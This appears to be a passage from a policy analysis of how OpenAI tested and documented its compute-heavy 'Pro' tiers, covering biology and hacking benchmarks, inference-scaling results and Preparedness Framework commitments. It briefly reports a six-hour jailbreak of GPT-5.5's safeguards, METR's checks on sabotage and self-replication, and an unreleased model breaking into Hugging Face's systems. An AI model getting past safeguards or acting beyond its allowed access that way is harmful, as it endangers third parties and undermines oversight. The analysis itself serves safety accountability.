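There is much less to compare in cybersecurity. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and wrote only that they "perform slightly higher than previous models". It used 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges because of technical problems. OpenAI didn't report which of the two did better, but it apparently saw no difference worth mentioning. Because OpenAI scores single attempts on CVE-Bench, a small gap here is mildly reassuring.

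OpenAI didn't run the capture-the-flag challenges on Pro because GPT-5.5 had "saturated" them, meaning that it scored too high for the test to separate stronger models. This is a fair reason not to spend money on the test. But a saturated test can't show that Pro is no better than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI needed harder tests to measure either model's ability.

GPT-5.5 also scored near the maximum on the simulated networks, succeeding at least once in 16 tries in 14 of the 15 scenarios. The results table has no column for Pro, which could have succeeded in at most one more.

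To test for the Critical threshold, OpenAI ran a harder evaluation, VulnLMP, with a lot of compute. GPT-5.5 looked for flaws in widely used software, using a scaffold that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. The model found credible leads but did not develop any into a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence that GPT-5.5 was High in cybersecurity but not Critical.

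This is more useful for judging GPT-5.5 Pro than a score on another saturated benchmark would have been. The scaffold gave the base model far more computation than a single Pro request normally would, along with a way to check whether a result was real. OpenAI attributed the failures mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue, not to too narrow a search. More parallel chains would widen the search, but they could also improve judgment if Pro used them to compare plans. OpenAI published no Pro result that would settle this.

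Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive hacking skills, leave more room for a Pro tier to improve. On a set of 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved seven at least once, but its average success rate was only 26%, or about 41% on the seven it solved. A Pro tier that ran several complete attempts and recognized the successful one could raise the overall rate from 26% toward 64%, or seven of 11. GPT-5.4 had solved five scenarios, with an average success rate of 9%.

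In the GPT-5 card's tests on simulated networks, the length of the runs seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved no scenario, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario in two of its 30 attempts. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini became the first model to solve the online retailer scenario, which o3 had failed to solve. OpenAI thought gpt-5-thinking probably did worse because it typically stopped sooner. OpenAI did not rerun these tests in the Pro setting. The larger model's score evidently understated what the GPT-5 family could do, and a customer could get a better result without a Pro subscription.

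Neither card gives a Pro score for AI self-improvement in its text, and the GPT-5.5 card's tables on refusals and prompt injection have no Pro column. The published comparisons measure only the Pro tiers' capabilities, so they don't show whether those tiers refuse harmful requests as often as their base models.

### AISI's results with larger token limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of extra compute on hacking more thoroughly than anyone else, though it did so on ordinary models with more tokens or more attempts, not on Pro tiers. Before the release of GPT-5.5, it tested the model on short, self-contained hacking tasks. OpenAI published the results for the hardest group, which AISI rates as expert level:

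| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one success in five (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

Allowing five attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.5's solve rate by about 24 points and GPT-5.4's by 19. Both gains are larger than the 14-point gap between the models on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks within five attempts. It would have solved more than 99% if it had had the same two-in-three chance on every task, so there were probably a few tasks it could not solve however often it tried.

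These two scores give a rough range for a Pro tier on the same tasks, from about 67% if its extra compute didn't help to about 90% if it ran five complete attempts and always recognized a success. The margins of error are wide enough that the true range could be much narrower.

AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks and up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and scores were still rising at both limits. The model can therefore score higher on both than it did in these tests, even without a Pro tier.

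The institute had reported the same pattern in March 2026, in work with Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so further gains continue but cost more and more. Even at the 50-million limit, the average run cost only about $10, and the most expensive less than $60.

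AISI acknowledged that the samples were too small to determine exact success rates and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. It tested only hacking, and it cited METR results suggesting that gains may not continue in the same way for all software engineering.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated time horizons for hacking tasks, this time at a success rate of 80%. For the strongest models, the horizon was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent but weaker model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

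The jump to 14 hours is less certain than the rest. The longest task in AISI's set takes a human expert 12 hours, so any estimate above that comes from extending a fitted curve. But results on individual tasks are also consistent with an increase. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

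Across models released over the past year, performance appeared to improve about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less from many short attempts, so letting the base model run for longer probably matters more for the latest models.

More compute again made little difference on HealthBench. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and hacking, and small where feedback is weak or absent. GPT-5.5 Pro's seven-point gain on biochemistry questions doesn't fit this very neatly, but it is small compared with the gains AISI saw in hacking, so the two findings don't seriously conflict.

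By May 2026, AISI's short tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest models properly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. A Pro tier couldn't improve on that, so these tasks can't show whether it is more capable.

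The simulated network, "The Last Ones", still left room for higher scores. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 card that the model completed it in one of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three of ten. AISI doesn't explain the change, but it may be chance, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would often produce either result.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and an accidental biology run

An accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research skills, set off the March 2026 criticism. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Claude Opus 4.6 started the wrong version while running tests for the authors' safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

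GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools on Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about interpreting figures from scientific papers. This was described as comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, which is impressive because a tool such as an image cropper can help a model read a small chart.

The run has serious gaps as evidence about Pro tiers, though. The authors wrote that they noticed "quite a high uplift" over GPT-5.2 Thinking but did not publish the Thinking score, so readers can't calculate the gain. They gave a number for only one part of the benchmark. Reading figures is also a general scientific skill, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

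### GPT-5.5 Pro on office documents

An independent comparison from ordinary office work shows a smaller effect. The researchers behind *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) put questions about office documents to GPT-5.5 at four levels of thinking and at two levels of Pro:

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking, lightest | About 59.1% |
| Thinking, heaviest | About 59.8% |
| Pro, standard | 61.55% |
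| Pro, extended | 63.09% |

The heaviest Thinking setting used roughly twice the compute of the lightest and scored less than a point higher. Moving to Pro added another two to three points. The researchers concluded that changing tier helped more than thinking for longer within a tier. This fits OpenAI's description of Pro as a different way of using compute, not simply a longer chain of thought.

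The extended Pro setting took almost seven times as long per question as the lightest Thinking setting, for a gain of four points. The gain was close to the limit of what the test could detect. The margin of error for standard Pro almost overlapped with that of the heaviest Thinking setting, and the margin for extended Pro did overlap with it.

### o1-pro and o3-pro

OpenAI's system cards for o1 and o3 and its launch announcements for the two Pro tiers contain no dangerous-capability score for o1-pro or o3-pro. OpenAI could have added one to the GPT-5 card, but the text compares its new models with o3 instead.

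What OpenAI did publish at launch were scores in math, science and programming, where it reported that each Pro tier beat its base model. It put particular weight on the "4/4 reliability" test. That test and the pass@12 scoring of the hacking challenges respond to opposite ends of a model's ability:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Four out of four | At least one in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 72% |
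| 20% | 0.2% | 93% |
| 80% | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 66% | Almost 100% |

Raising a model's chance of success from 80% to 90% greatly improves its score on the launch test but barely changes its pass@12 score. An increase from 10% to 20% has a large effect on pass@12 and almost none on the launch test. OpenAI's launch results therefore provide little evidence about whether o1-pro or o3-pro could carry out attacks at which the base model usually fails.

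Gains in reliability are more relevant to biology, where a novice may depend on the model being right the first time. If o3-pro's better reliability in science carried over to laboratory troubleshooting, o3-pro would have been more useful to a novice than o3, even if both models knew the same facts.

Independent tests by LiveBench and Epoch AI put o3-pro about level with o3 overall, but these results are broad averages, which can hide a gain in one subject. Even within one field, GPT-5.5 Pro gained seven points on a biochemistry test and none on a test of protein-binding prediction.

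## How OpenAI's later system cards treated Pro tiers

OpenAI first discussed a Pro tier in a system card in August 2025, two months after it released o3-pro. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards, it relied mainly on tests of the ordinary model and added tests of the Pro setting where it thought the extra compute might matter. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card, published between those two, did not mention Pro. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a higher level of reasoning effort and a mode that uses several agents, so the cards needed to cover more than one compute-heavy setting.

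### GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it had not rerun its tests of refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and deception on gpt-5-thinking-pro, and called its results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro setting. In the section on dangerous capabilities, it made an exception for biology and tested the Pro setting too, because parallel compute "can further increase performance on some evaluations" and gpt-5-thinking was "near the High threshold" in that area.

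OpenAI did not mention Pro in its descriptions of the hacking and AI research tests. The exception for biology implies that it relied on the ordinary model in those two areas, where it rated that model below High.

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology "inside or outside of a parallel test time compute setting". The biology results for Pro could therefore have led to stricter safeguards only if they had suggested that the model was approaching Critical. OpenAI also stated that its monitoring covered all gpt-5-thinking traffic, explicitly including the Pro setting. This was an improvement, because OpenAI had not said whether the biology monitor on o3 also covered o3-pro. The monitoring uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether each answer is safe to show.

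The proxy claim is plausible for tests of behavior, but it depends on how Pro chooses its final answer, which OpenAI has not described. On difficult biology prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 92.1% of the time. Suppose Pro ran five independent chains, each with a 7.9% chance of giving an unsafe answer. At least one of the five would be unsafe about 34% of the time, and Pro would return an unsafe answer in all of those cases if it always selected a full answer over a refusal. A majority vote would lower the rate to about 0.4%.

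The real range is probably much narrower, since a model may fail repeatedly on the same few prompts and resist the rest. The monitor would also check whatever Pro returned. Still, two products with the same weights and safety training can refuse at different rates.

METR explained its safety margin more clearly than OpenAI did. After testing gpt-5-thinking, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or replicate itself outside its developer's control. METR expected these conclusions to hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which had raised its time horizon estimate from about an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours. If the Pro setting added less than that, METR's conclusions apply to it too.

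METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI. According to a summary in the card, one was that OpenAI knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would "drastically improve performance". OpenAI was about to sell a Pro setting of the same model, so it presumably thought that parallel compute did not drastically improve performance.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

Critics found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) did not mention a Pro tier and omitted the earlier sentence about proxies, although OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day.

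OpenAI's reasons for measuring Pro in biology applied at least as strongly to these models as to GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in an appendix to the GPT-5.4 card that its later GPT-5 reasoning models had turned out stronger in biology than GPT-5.

The most charitable explanation is that a test of GPT-5.4 Pro would not have changed the safeguards. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, and wrote that the model "does not have a plausible chance" of reaching High in AI self-improvement. A Pro result could have changed a rating only if the model was close to Critical in biology or cybersecurity.

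OpenAI did not make this argument, and readers of the card could not have checked it. The card's four biology tests measure laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached High. Later cards added tests of protein and DNA design, which bear on Critical. OpenAI did not add its cybersecurity test for ruling out Critical until GPT-5.5. The March card therefore gave outsiders little idea how far either version of GPT-5.4 was from the Critical threshold.

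OpenAI did not state the reasoning setting it used for its own dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Irregular, which ran the outside hacking tests, used a near-final version at a setting called "xhigh" and allowed it up to 1,000 turns per challenge. These results are a better guide to GPT-5.4 Pro than results at an ordinary setting, but they come from a single model without the Pro setting.

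OpenAI added the appendix on March 17 for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. In a table of biology results, OpenAI labels the tacit-knowledge scores "cons@32", the label it had used in the o1 card for what is probably a vote among 32 answers, and the other three tests "pass@1". The GPT-5 card's note on margins of error had suggested that all the biology scores came from single answers, but this was evidently wrong for the tacit-knowledge test.

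This helps OpenAI's case, because a base model that votes among 32 answers already has much of the benefit of parallel compute. It also makes GPT-5.5 Pro's score above the expert level on that test harder to interpret, because voting had already helped the ordinary model if OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 the same way.

In the same table, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65.0% on the tacit-knowledge test when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 83.8% when it counted them as successes. The expert consensus was 80%, so the model was below or above it depending on how refusals were counted.

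### OpenAI's revised view of GPT-5 in biology

In the March appendix, OpenAI also said it now believed that GPT-5 "in fact did not reach High capability in biology". Its main evidence was a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from several companies, including GPT-5 in the later part of the study.

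The main outcome was whether participants completed a series of tasks resembling reverse genetics, a method of producing viruses from copies of their genetic material. In the group with AI models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. Averaged across tasks, AI access made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could have reduced success or increased it substantially.

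This makes it less likely that o3-pro warranted a High rating, because o3 and gpt-5-thinking had performed about equally well in SecureBio's biology tests for the GPT-5 card. However, OpenAI did not say whether any participant used a Pro tier. It acknowledged that results might be better in "more optimized conditions", but wrote, "that is not the relevant standard for this determination".

OpenAI's reasoning here is hard to reconcile with its decision in August 2025 to measure gpt-5-thinking-pro because a heavier setting could raise scores. The reasoning is fair if "optimized conditions" means unusually skilled or motivated users, but it is harder to defend for a Pro tier, which any novice can use by paying for a subscription.

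### GPT-5.5

In the introduction to its April 2026 GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 run with parallel compute. In most cases, it treated test results from the ordinary model as "strong proxies" for Pro. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the parallel compute setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

OpenAI could now justify testing Pro by citing a change in either the risk or the safeguards the product needs. For GPT-5, it had cited only possible gains in scores and closeness to a threshold. The new wording is also vaguer because OpenAI did not say how large an effect must be to count as material.

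OpenAI reported Pro results on some of the biology tests and one hacking test, but did not always explain why it thought Pro might change the risk. It gave a reason for omitting Pro results only for the saturated capture-the-flag challenges, not for the simulated networks.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro on protein-binding prediction, a biology test, even though GPT-5.5 scored close to zero on it. OpenAI seems to have decided that biology as a whole deserved Pro tests, which is more cautious than testing Pro only where the base model's score is close to the threshold.

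OpenAI published no Pro scores for AI self-improvement, where it again saw no plausible chance of a High rating. This fits the rule better, because GPT-5.5 would have had to improve a great deal to reach High, which OpenAI defines roughly as matching a mid-career research engineer.

The new wording appeared a few weeks after *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism prompted it. OpenAI did not mention the post in the card. It had used the phrases "strong proxies" and "parallel test time compute" the previous August, so it may have returned to its earlier practice.

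On April 24, a day after publishing the card, OpenAI updated it to cover API safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but described none specific to Pro. Companies that serve many users can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI also made arrangements with some customers who do a lot of security work, either to keep content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk or to share information about threats.

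If GPT-5.5's safety results are good proxies for Pro's, Pro shares its weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other red-teaming campaigns. A gap in the shared safeguards may matter more for Pro because Pro could give a successful attacker better help than the ordinary model could.

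### Effort settings from GPT-5.6 onward

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added new ways to use more computation on an answer. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* introduced a "max" reasoning effort, which gives the model the most time to think, and an "ultra" mode, in which the model delegates parts of a job to other agents. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, both were available only for Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also offered Pro as a mode that programmers could switch on at any effort setting.

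At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing during the preview. When it released them more widely in July, it treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity, and none as High in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A rating for a model that runs in several modes is only reliable if it holds for the most capable mode.

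OpenAI was more explicit about settings in August, when it updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for reasoning effort. According to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those on harmful content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for "the vast majority of usage". It ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

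This division makes sense because tests of everyday behavior should reflect what most people use, while tests for dangerous skills should reflect what a determined attacker would use. It is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for a year earlier, that OpenAI run its Preparedness tests on the strongest version. It was also a clear improvement on the o3 card, in which OpenAI gave the reasoning setting for only a few tests.

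Maximum reasoning effort is not necessarily the most capable setting. Pro mode adds compute separately from effort, and ultra mode uses several agents. OpenAI's description of its method covers effort but neither of these modes. If Pro mode runs parallel reasoning chains, a test at maximum effort still misses the part of the product that critics have been asking about.

The phrase "upper bound" is also too strong, because later in the same card OpenAI repeated its usual warning that its tests "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". Maximum effort probably gives the highest score OpenAI could get from its standard test setup, which is useful, but a Pro tier is a different setup.

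Behavior tests at the lowest setting also don't measure the effects of longer reasoning at the highest one. Longer reasoning may improve refusals but also make any harmful answer more useful.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI discussed the rating publicly in *Path to Astra* before the release, and it planned to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking skills at first. Critical is the highest rating, so the extra compute in a Pro tier can't move the model past another threshold. The remaining question for a Pro test in cybersecurity is whether the safeguards would be strong enough for a more capable version.

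OpenAI also updated the Astra card after release, adding an appendix on September 29 about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and existing agent software (OpenAI, 2026). Like o3-pro, dots run on a model that already had a card, but OpenAI gave them an appendix. An agent that works continuously raises new questions about supervision, while o3-pro mostly did the same work as o3 with more compute. Even so, OpenAI could use the same format for a Pro tier.

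When OpenAI shuts down o3-pro, customers who follow its advice will move to GPT-6.1 Sol with Pro mode on. Testing GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort would not settle the issue that o3-pro raised unless OpenAI ran the test with Pro mode on or showed that the mode makes little difference.

### Who decides when a model is near a threshold

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 amount to a rough rule. It relies on the base model's results unless the model is close enough to a threshold that extra compute might push the Pro tier over it. The cards with clear statements about settings compare as follows:

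| Card | Heavier setting | What OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities | What it wrote about the heavier setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Pro | The ordinary model, plus Pro in biology | Proxies for most tests, and High in biology in either setting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Pro | The ordinary model | Nothing about Pro |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Pro | The ordinary model, plus Pro on some biology and hacking tests | Proxies, except where Pro could materially change risk or safeguards |
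| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Higher effort on a slider | Maximum reasoning effort | Maximum effort gives an upper bound |

The rule is reasonable, but applying it requires an estimate of how much Pro can add to the base model's score. The Pro tier needs its own test if the base score plus the most Pro could add would reach the worrying level. For example, if that level is 80% and the base model scores 70%, Pro needs its own test if it could add 15 points, but not if it could add at most five.

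OpenAI usually publishes b and often publishes a reference level that can stand in for T, but the GPT-5 card, which relied on proxies, gave no estimate of the gain g. The GPT-5.5 results give a few values for g, but these varied from test to test and may differ for other models. This approach risks circularity, because OpenAI may decide that Pro needs no test based on a gain that only testing Pro would reveal. Repeated runs of the base model could provide an estimate instead.

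Ratings also depend on more than scores. In the March appendix, OpenAI wrote that automated tests are proxies and that its decisions should rest on "holistic judgment". Its Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating for GPT-5, but OpenAI did not name a person or group responsible for decisions about Pro in either the GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 card, or give a score that would trigger a test. It wrote that "we also chose" to measure Pro for GPT-5, and that "we judge" the setting could matter for GPT-5.5.

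Such judgments are hard to reconstruct from outside, as the case of GPT-5.4 mini shows. It scored 81% on the professional hacking challenges and 83% on CVE-Bench, compared with 88% and 86% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI treated the larger model as High in cybersecurity because it had met all three of OpenAI's warning levels and OpenAI could not rule out that it was High. OpenAI rated the smaller model below High, but the appendix gave no reason for the difference and no score on the third test, the simulated networks. There may be a good reason, such as a much weaker result on those networks, but readers can't tell how close GPT-5.4 mini came to High.

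OpenAI provided more detail in the August 2026 card. In biology, it reported that both updated models exceeded its reference levels on three of the four tests for High and neither of the two for Critical. Readers can learn much more about the remaining margin from these counts than from a rating alone. The Critical count isn't entirely clear, though, because the table that follows lists three tests.

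When a system card includes results for Pro, readers can tell that OpenAI decided to test it, but they often can't tell when OpenAI decided not to. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI may have concluded that the model was far from Critical, tested Pro and kept the results private, or not considered the question. OpenAI could have clarified which with one sentence in the card.

OpenAI's reason for measuring gpt-5-thinking-pro on biology tests, that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make biological threats, would also have justified measuring o3-pro two months earlier. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of providing such help when it released o3, and it used the same phrase for GPT-5 in August. It may have adopted this reasoning only after o3-pro came out. The laboratory trial it cited in March 2026 suggests that the tests probably wouldn't have moved o3-pro to High, but OpenAI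 didn't have that evidence in June 2025.

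## What OpenAI's framework, the law and other laboratories' practice ask for

No rule in force when OpenAI released o1-pro or o3-pro clearly required a separate system card. Critics have a better argument about testing, because OpenAI committed in both versions of its Preparedness Framework to measuring a model's dangerous capabilities at their strongest, and a Pro tier is a stronger way to run a model. California and the EU have since added legal duties, but these mostly concern new or modified models, and a Pro tier may not count as either.

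### The 2023 framework and o1-pro

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered both o1-pro launches, in ChatGPT in December 2024 and in the API in March 2025. In it, OpenAI promised to run its dangerous-capability tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including whenever there was "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

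OpenAI did not define effective compute. The term usually means training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. On that definition, o1-pro added no effective compute, because OpenAI had not trained anything new. OpenAI's own summary, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, supports this reading because it ties the rule to increases "during training runs". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also interprets the rule as being about training compute.

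Critics can point out that OpenAI also promised, in the same passage, to test after training. The stated purpose was to catch changes in capability, whatever their cause, and the doubling rule is only an example of when to test. Even if most of the tenfold price difference between o1-pro and o1 was profit, o1-pro could easily have used more than twice the compute. But critics would still have to show that the extra compute produced a "non-trivial" change in a dangerous capability, and OpenAI published no test that could show this.

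The framework's clause on how OpenAI tests models supports the critics better than its clause on when. OpenAI wanted to know the "worst known case" for each kind of risk, so it promised to test versions of its models enhanced by, for example, fine-tuning, tailored prompts and "language model programs". A language model program is code that calls a model several times and combines the results, and a Pro tier that uses parallel reasoning reasonably fits that description. In one of the framework's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and raise their forecast of the hacking risk as a result. OpenAI therefore accepted that a new way of using models could change a risk rating.

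OpenAI released o1 pro mode and the o1 card on the same day, so it knew about the o1 pro technique when it published the card. A worst-known-case test of o1 should have included that technique or something equally strong. The custom scaffolds OpenAI used for the card may have met this standard, but OpenAI did not mention o1 pro mode among them.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI mentioned system cards only as an example of its existing safety work. It promised to make reports and decisions visible to its board and within the company, but not to the public. OpenAI could therefore release o1-pro without a system card and stay within the framework, provided its tests of o1 had been strong enough to cover o1-pro too.

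### The 2025 framework and o3-pro

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, the day before o3 came out, applied to o3-pro. It covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of the protections for a model at a given threshold. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it had not yet rated any model High in biology, so it probably had no such report to rely on.

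Whether the framework covered o3-pro therefore depends mainly on whether o3-pro had a plausible chance of reaching High in biology. It probably did, because a plausible chance is a low standard and o3-pro was a stronger version of o3. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed o3 only eight weeks earlier, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of High. OpenAI could answer that the review found o3 below the threshold, and that more compute can't teach a model new facts.

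OpenAI also gave four examples of covered deployments. Each side could read them in its own favor:

| Example of a covered deployment | Reading that favors OpenAI | Reading that favors the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model released externally, such as o1 or o3 | o3-pro is o3, which OpenAI had tested | o3-pro had its own name, price and API listing, and it ranked first on Epoch AI's index |
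| An agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier | o3-pro was about level with o3 on independent benchmarks | o3-pro could use ChatGPT's tools, though so could o3 |
| A significant change in deployment conditions that makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable" | OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning access, released weights and significant new features, not extra compute | Extra compute can raise the scores on which the report rests |
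| Incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | OpenAI expected the gain, and it was modest | Outsiders can't judge the gain without dangerous-capability scores |

The example about deployment conditions comes closest to describing o3-pro, but it doesn't settle much. The existing report is the Capabilities Report, the test results that the Safety Advisory Group reviews before a release. Whether o3's report still applied to o3-pro depends on whether o3's scores were a good proxy for o3-pro's, which the two sides dispute.

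In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that models it distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. o3-pro was none of these, but the same reasoning favors OpenAI, because if new training doesn't ordinarily call for new measures, running the same weights for longer shouldn't either. The footnote makes an exception where there is "reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred", and critics could cite OpenAI's own advertising for o3-pro as such a reason.

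The Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and to give employees a summary on request. A record of a decision on o3-pro may therefore exist inside the company. If the group decided that o3's results were enough, OpenAI followed its procedure, even if outsiders would have decided differently. If nobody asked the group, OpenAI's position is much weaker.

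A covered model has to go through OpenAI's Scalable Evaluations, a set of automated tests, before release. OpenAI adopted them partly because it was releasing models more often. When it explained the change, it wrote that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". Pro tiers are an extreme case, since they involve no new training at all if they use the same weights as the standard models. OpenAI designed the tests to take little staff time across frequent releases, so staff time is a poor excuse for skipping them on o3-pro.

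OpenAI wrote in its framework's section on testing that its evaluations are meant to approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model, including by using "the highest-capability tier of system settings" and the best scaffolds available. This clause fits Pro tiers best. If Pro is a setting of o3, OpenAI should have tested o3 at that setting or built something comparable.

OpenAI never reported using anything like a Pro mode on the biology questions in the o3 card, although by April 2025 it had been selling o1 pro mode for four months and knew how to apply the same method to o3. OpenAI could reply that o3-pro was not yet on sale, so o3's highest setting was high reasoning effort, and that the clause describes what its tests are intended to do, not a minimum for each launch. This reply does little to explain why it reported no biology results with that kind of scaffold.

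This defense has since become harder to make. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called Pro a setting of gpt-5-thinking, and since GPT-5.6 it has been a mode that programmers switch on. Tests run only at maximum reasoning effort, like those of August 2026, may therefore not satisfy the clause.

The framework's rule on publication is looser. OpenAI promised to publish information about its results for "major deployments", including the scope of testing, capability evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. It did not define "major" or promise a system card. A paragraph in the o3-pro release note could have met this commitment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "Capabilities Report" as the new name for the company's old scorecard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to publish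 these reports with each new model launch.

o3-pro can fairly be described as a major deployment, since OpenAI sold it to both subscribers and programmers. OpenAI could argue that o3 was the major deployment and o3-pro a variant of it, but it had published Preparedness results for deep research and o3 Operator, which were also variants of o3. If o3-pro was a major deployment, OpenAI owed the public more than a link to the o3 card, though not necessarily a separate card for o3-pro.

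### Changes to the framework since 2025

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out in 2023.

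On September 1, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra as Critical. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 18, describes safety reviews at the stages of research, use by employees and release to the public. It also says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a model with a Pro mode would be a natural place to explain why results from the ordinary mode also apply to Pro mode.

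### The White House commitments

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which OpenAI cited in its 2023 framework. One was to report publicly on "model or system capabilities", limitations and appropriate uses. The companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the results of safety evaluations, including those in areas such as dangerous capabilities, as far as it was responsible to disclose them. The commitment covered generative models more powerful than the best available at the time, which included GPT-4.

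o1-pro and o3-pro were powerful enough to be within scope. The doubtful words are "new significant model". OpenAI can say that a Pro tier is not a new model, and that the o1 and o3 cards were the reports it had promised. Critics can say that the commitment was to report on systems as well as models, which is the same distinction Brundage drew when he explained the name "system card".

OpenAI's position fits the literal wording of the commitments better, because they call for a report when a company releases a model, and the word "system" appears in the description of what the company should report. The commitments were also voluntary and set no procedure for deciding disputes like this one.

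### California's SB 53 and GPT-5.4 Pro

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, after OpenAI had released o1-pro and o3-pro. It applied when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act's text.

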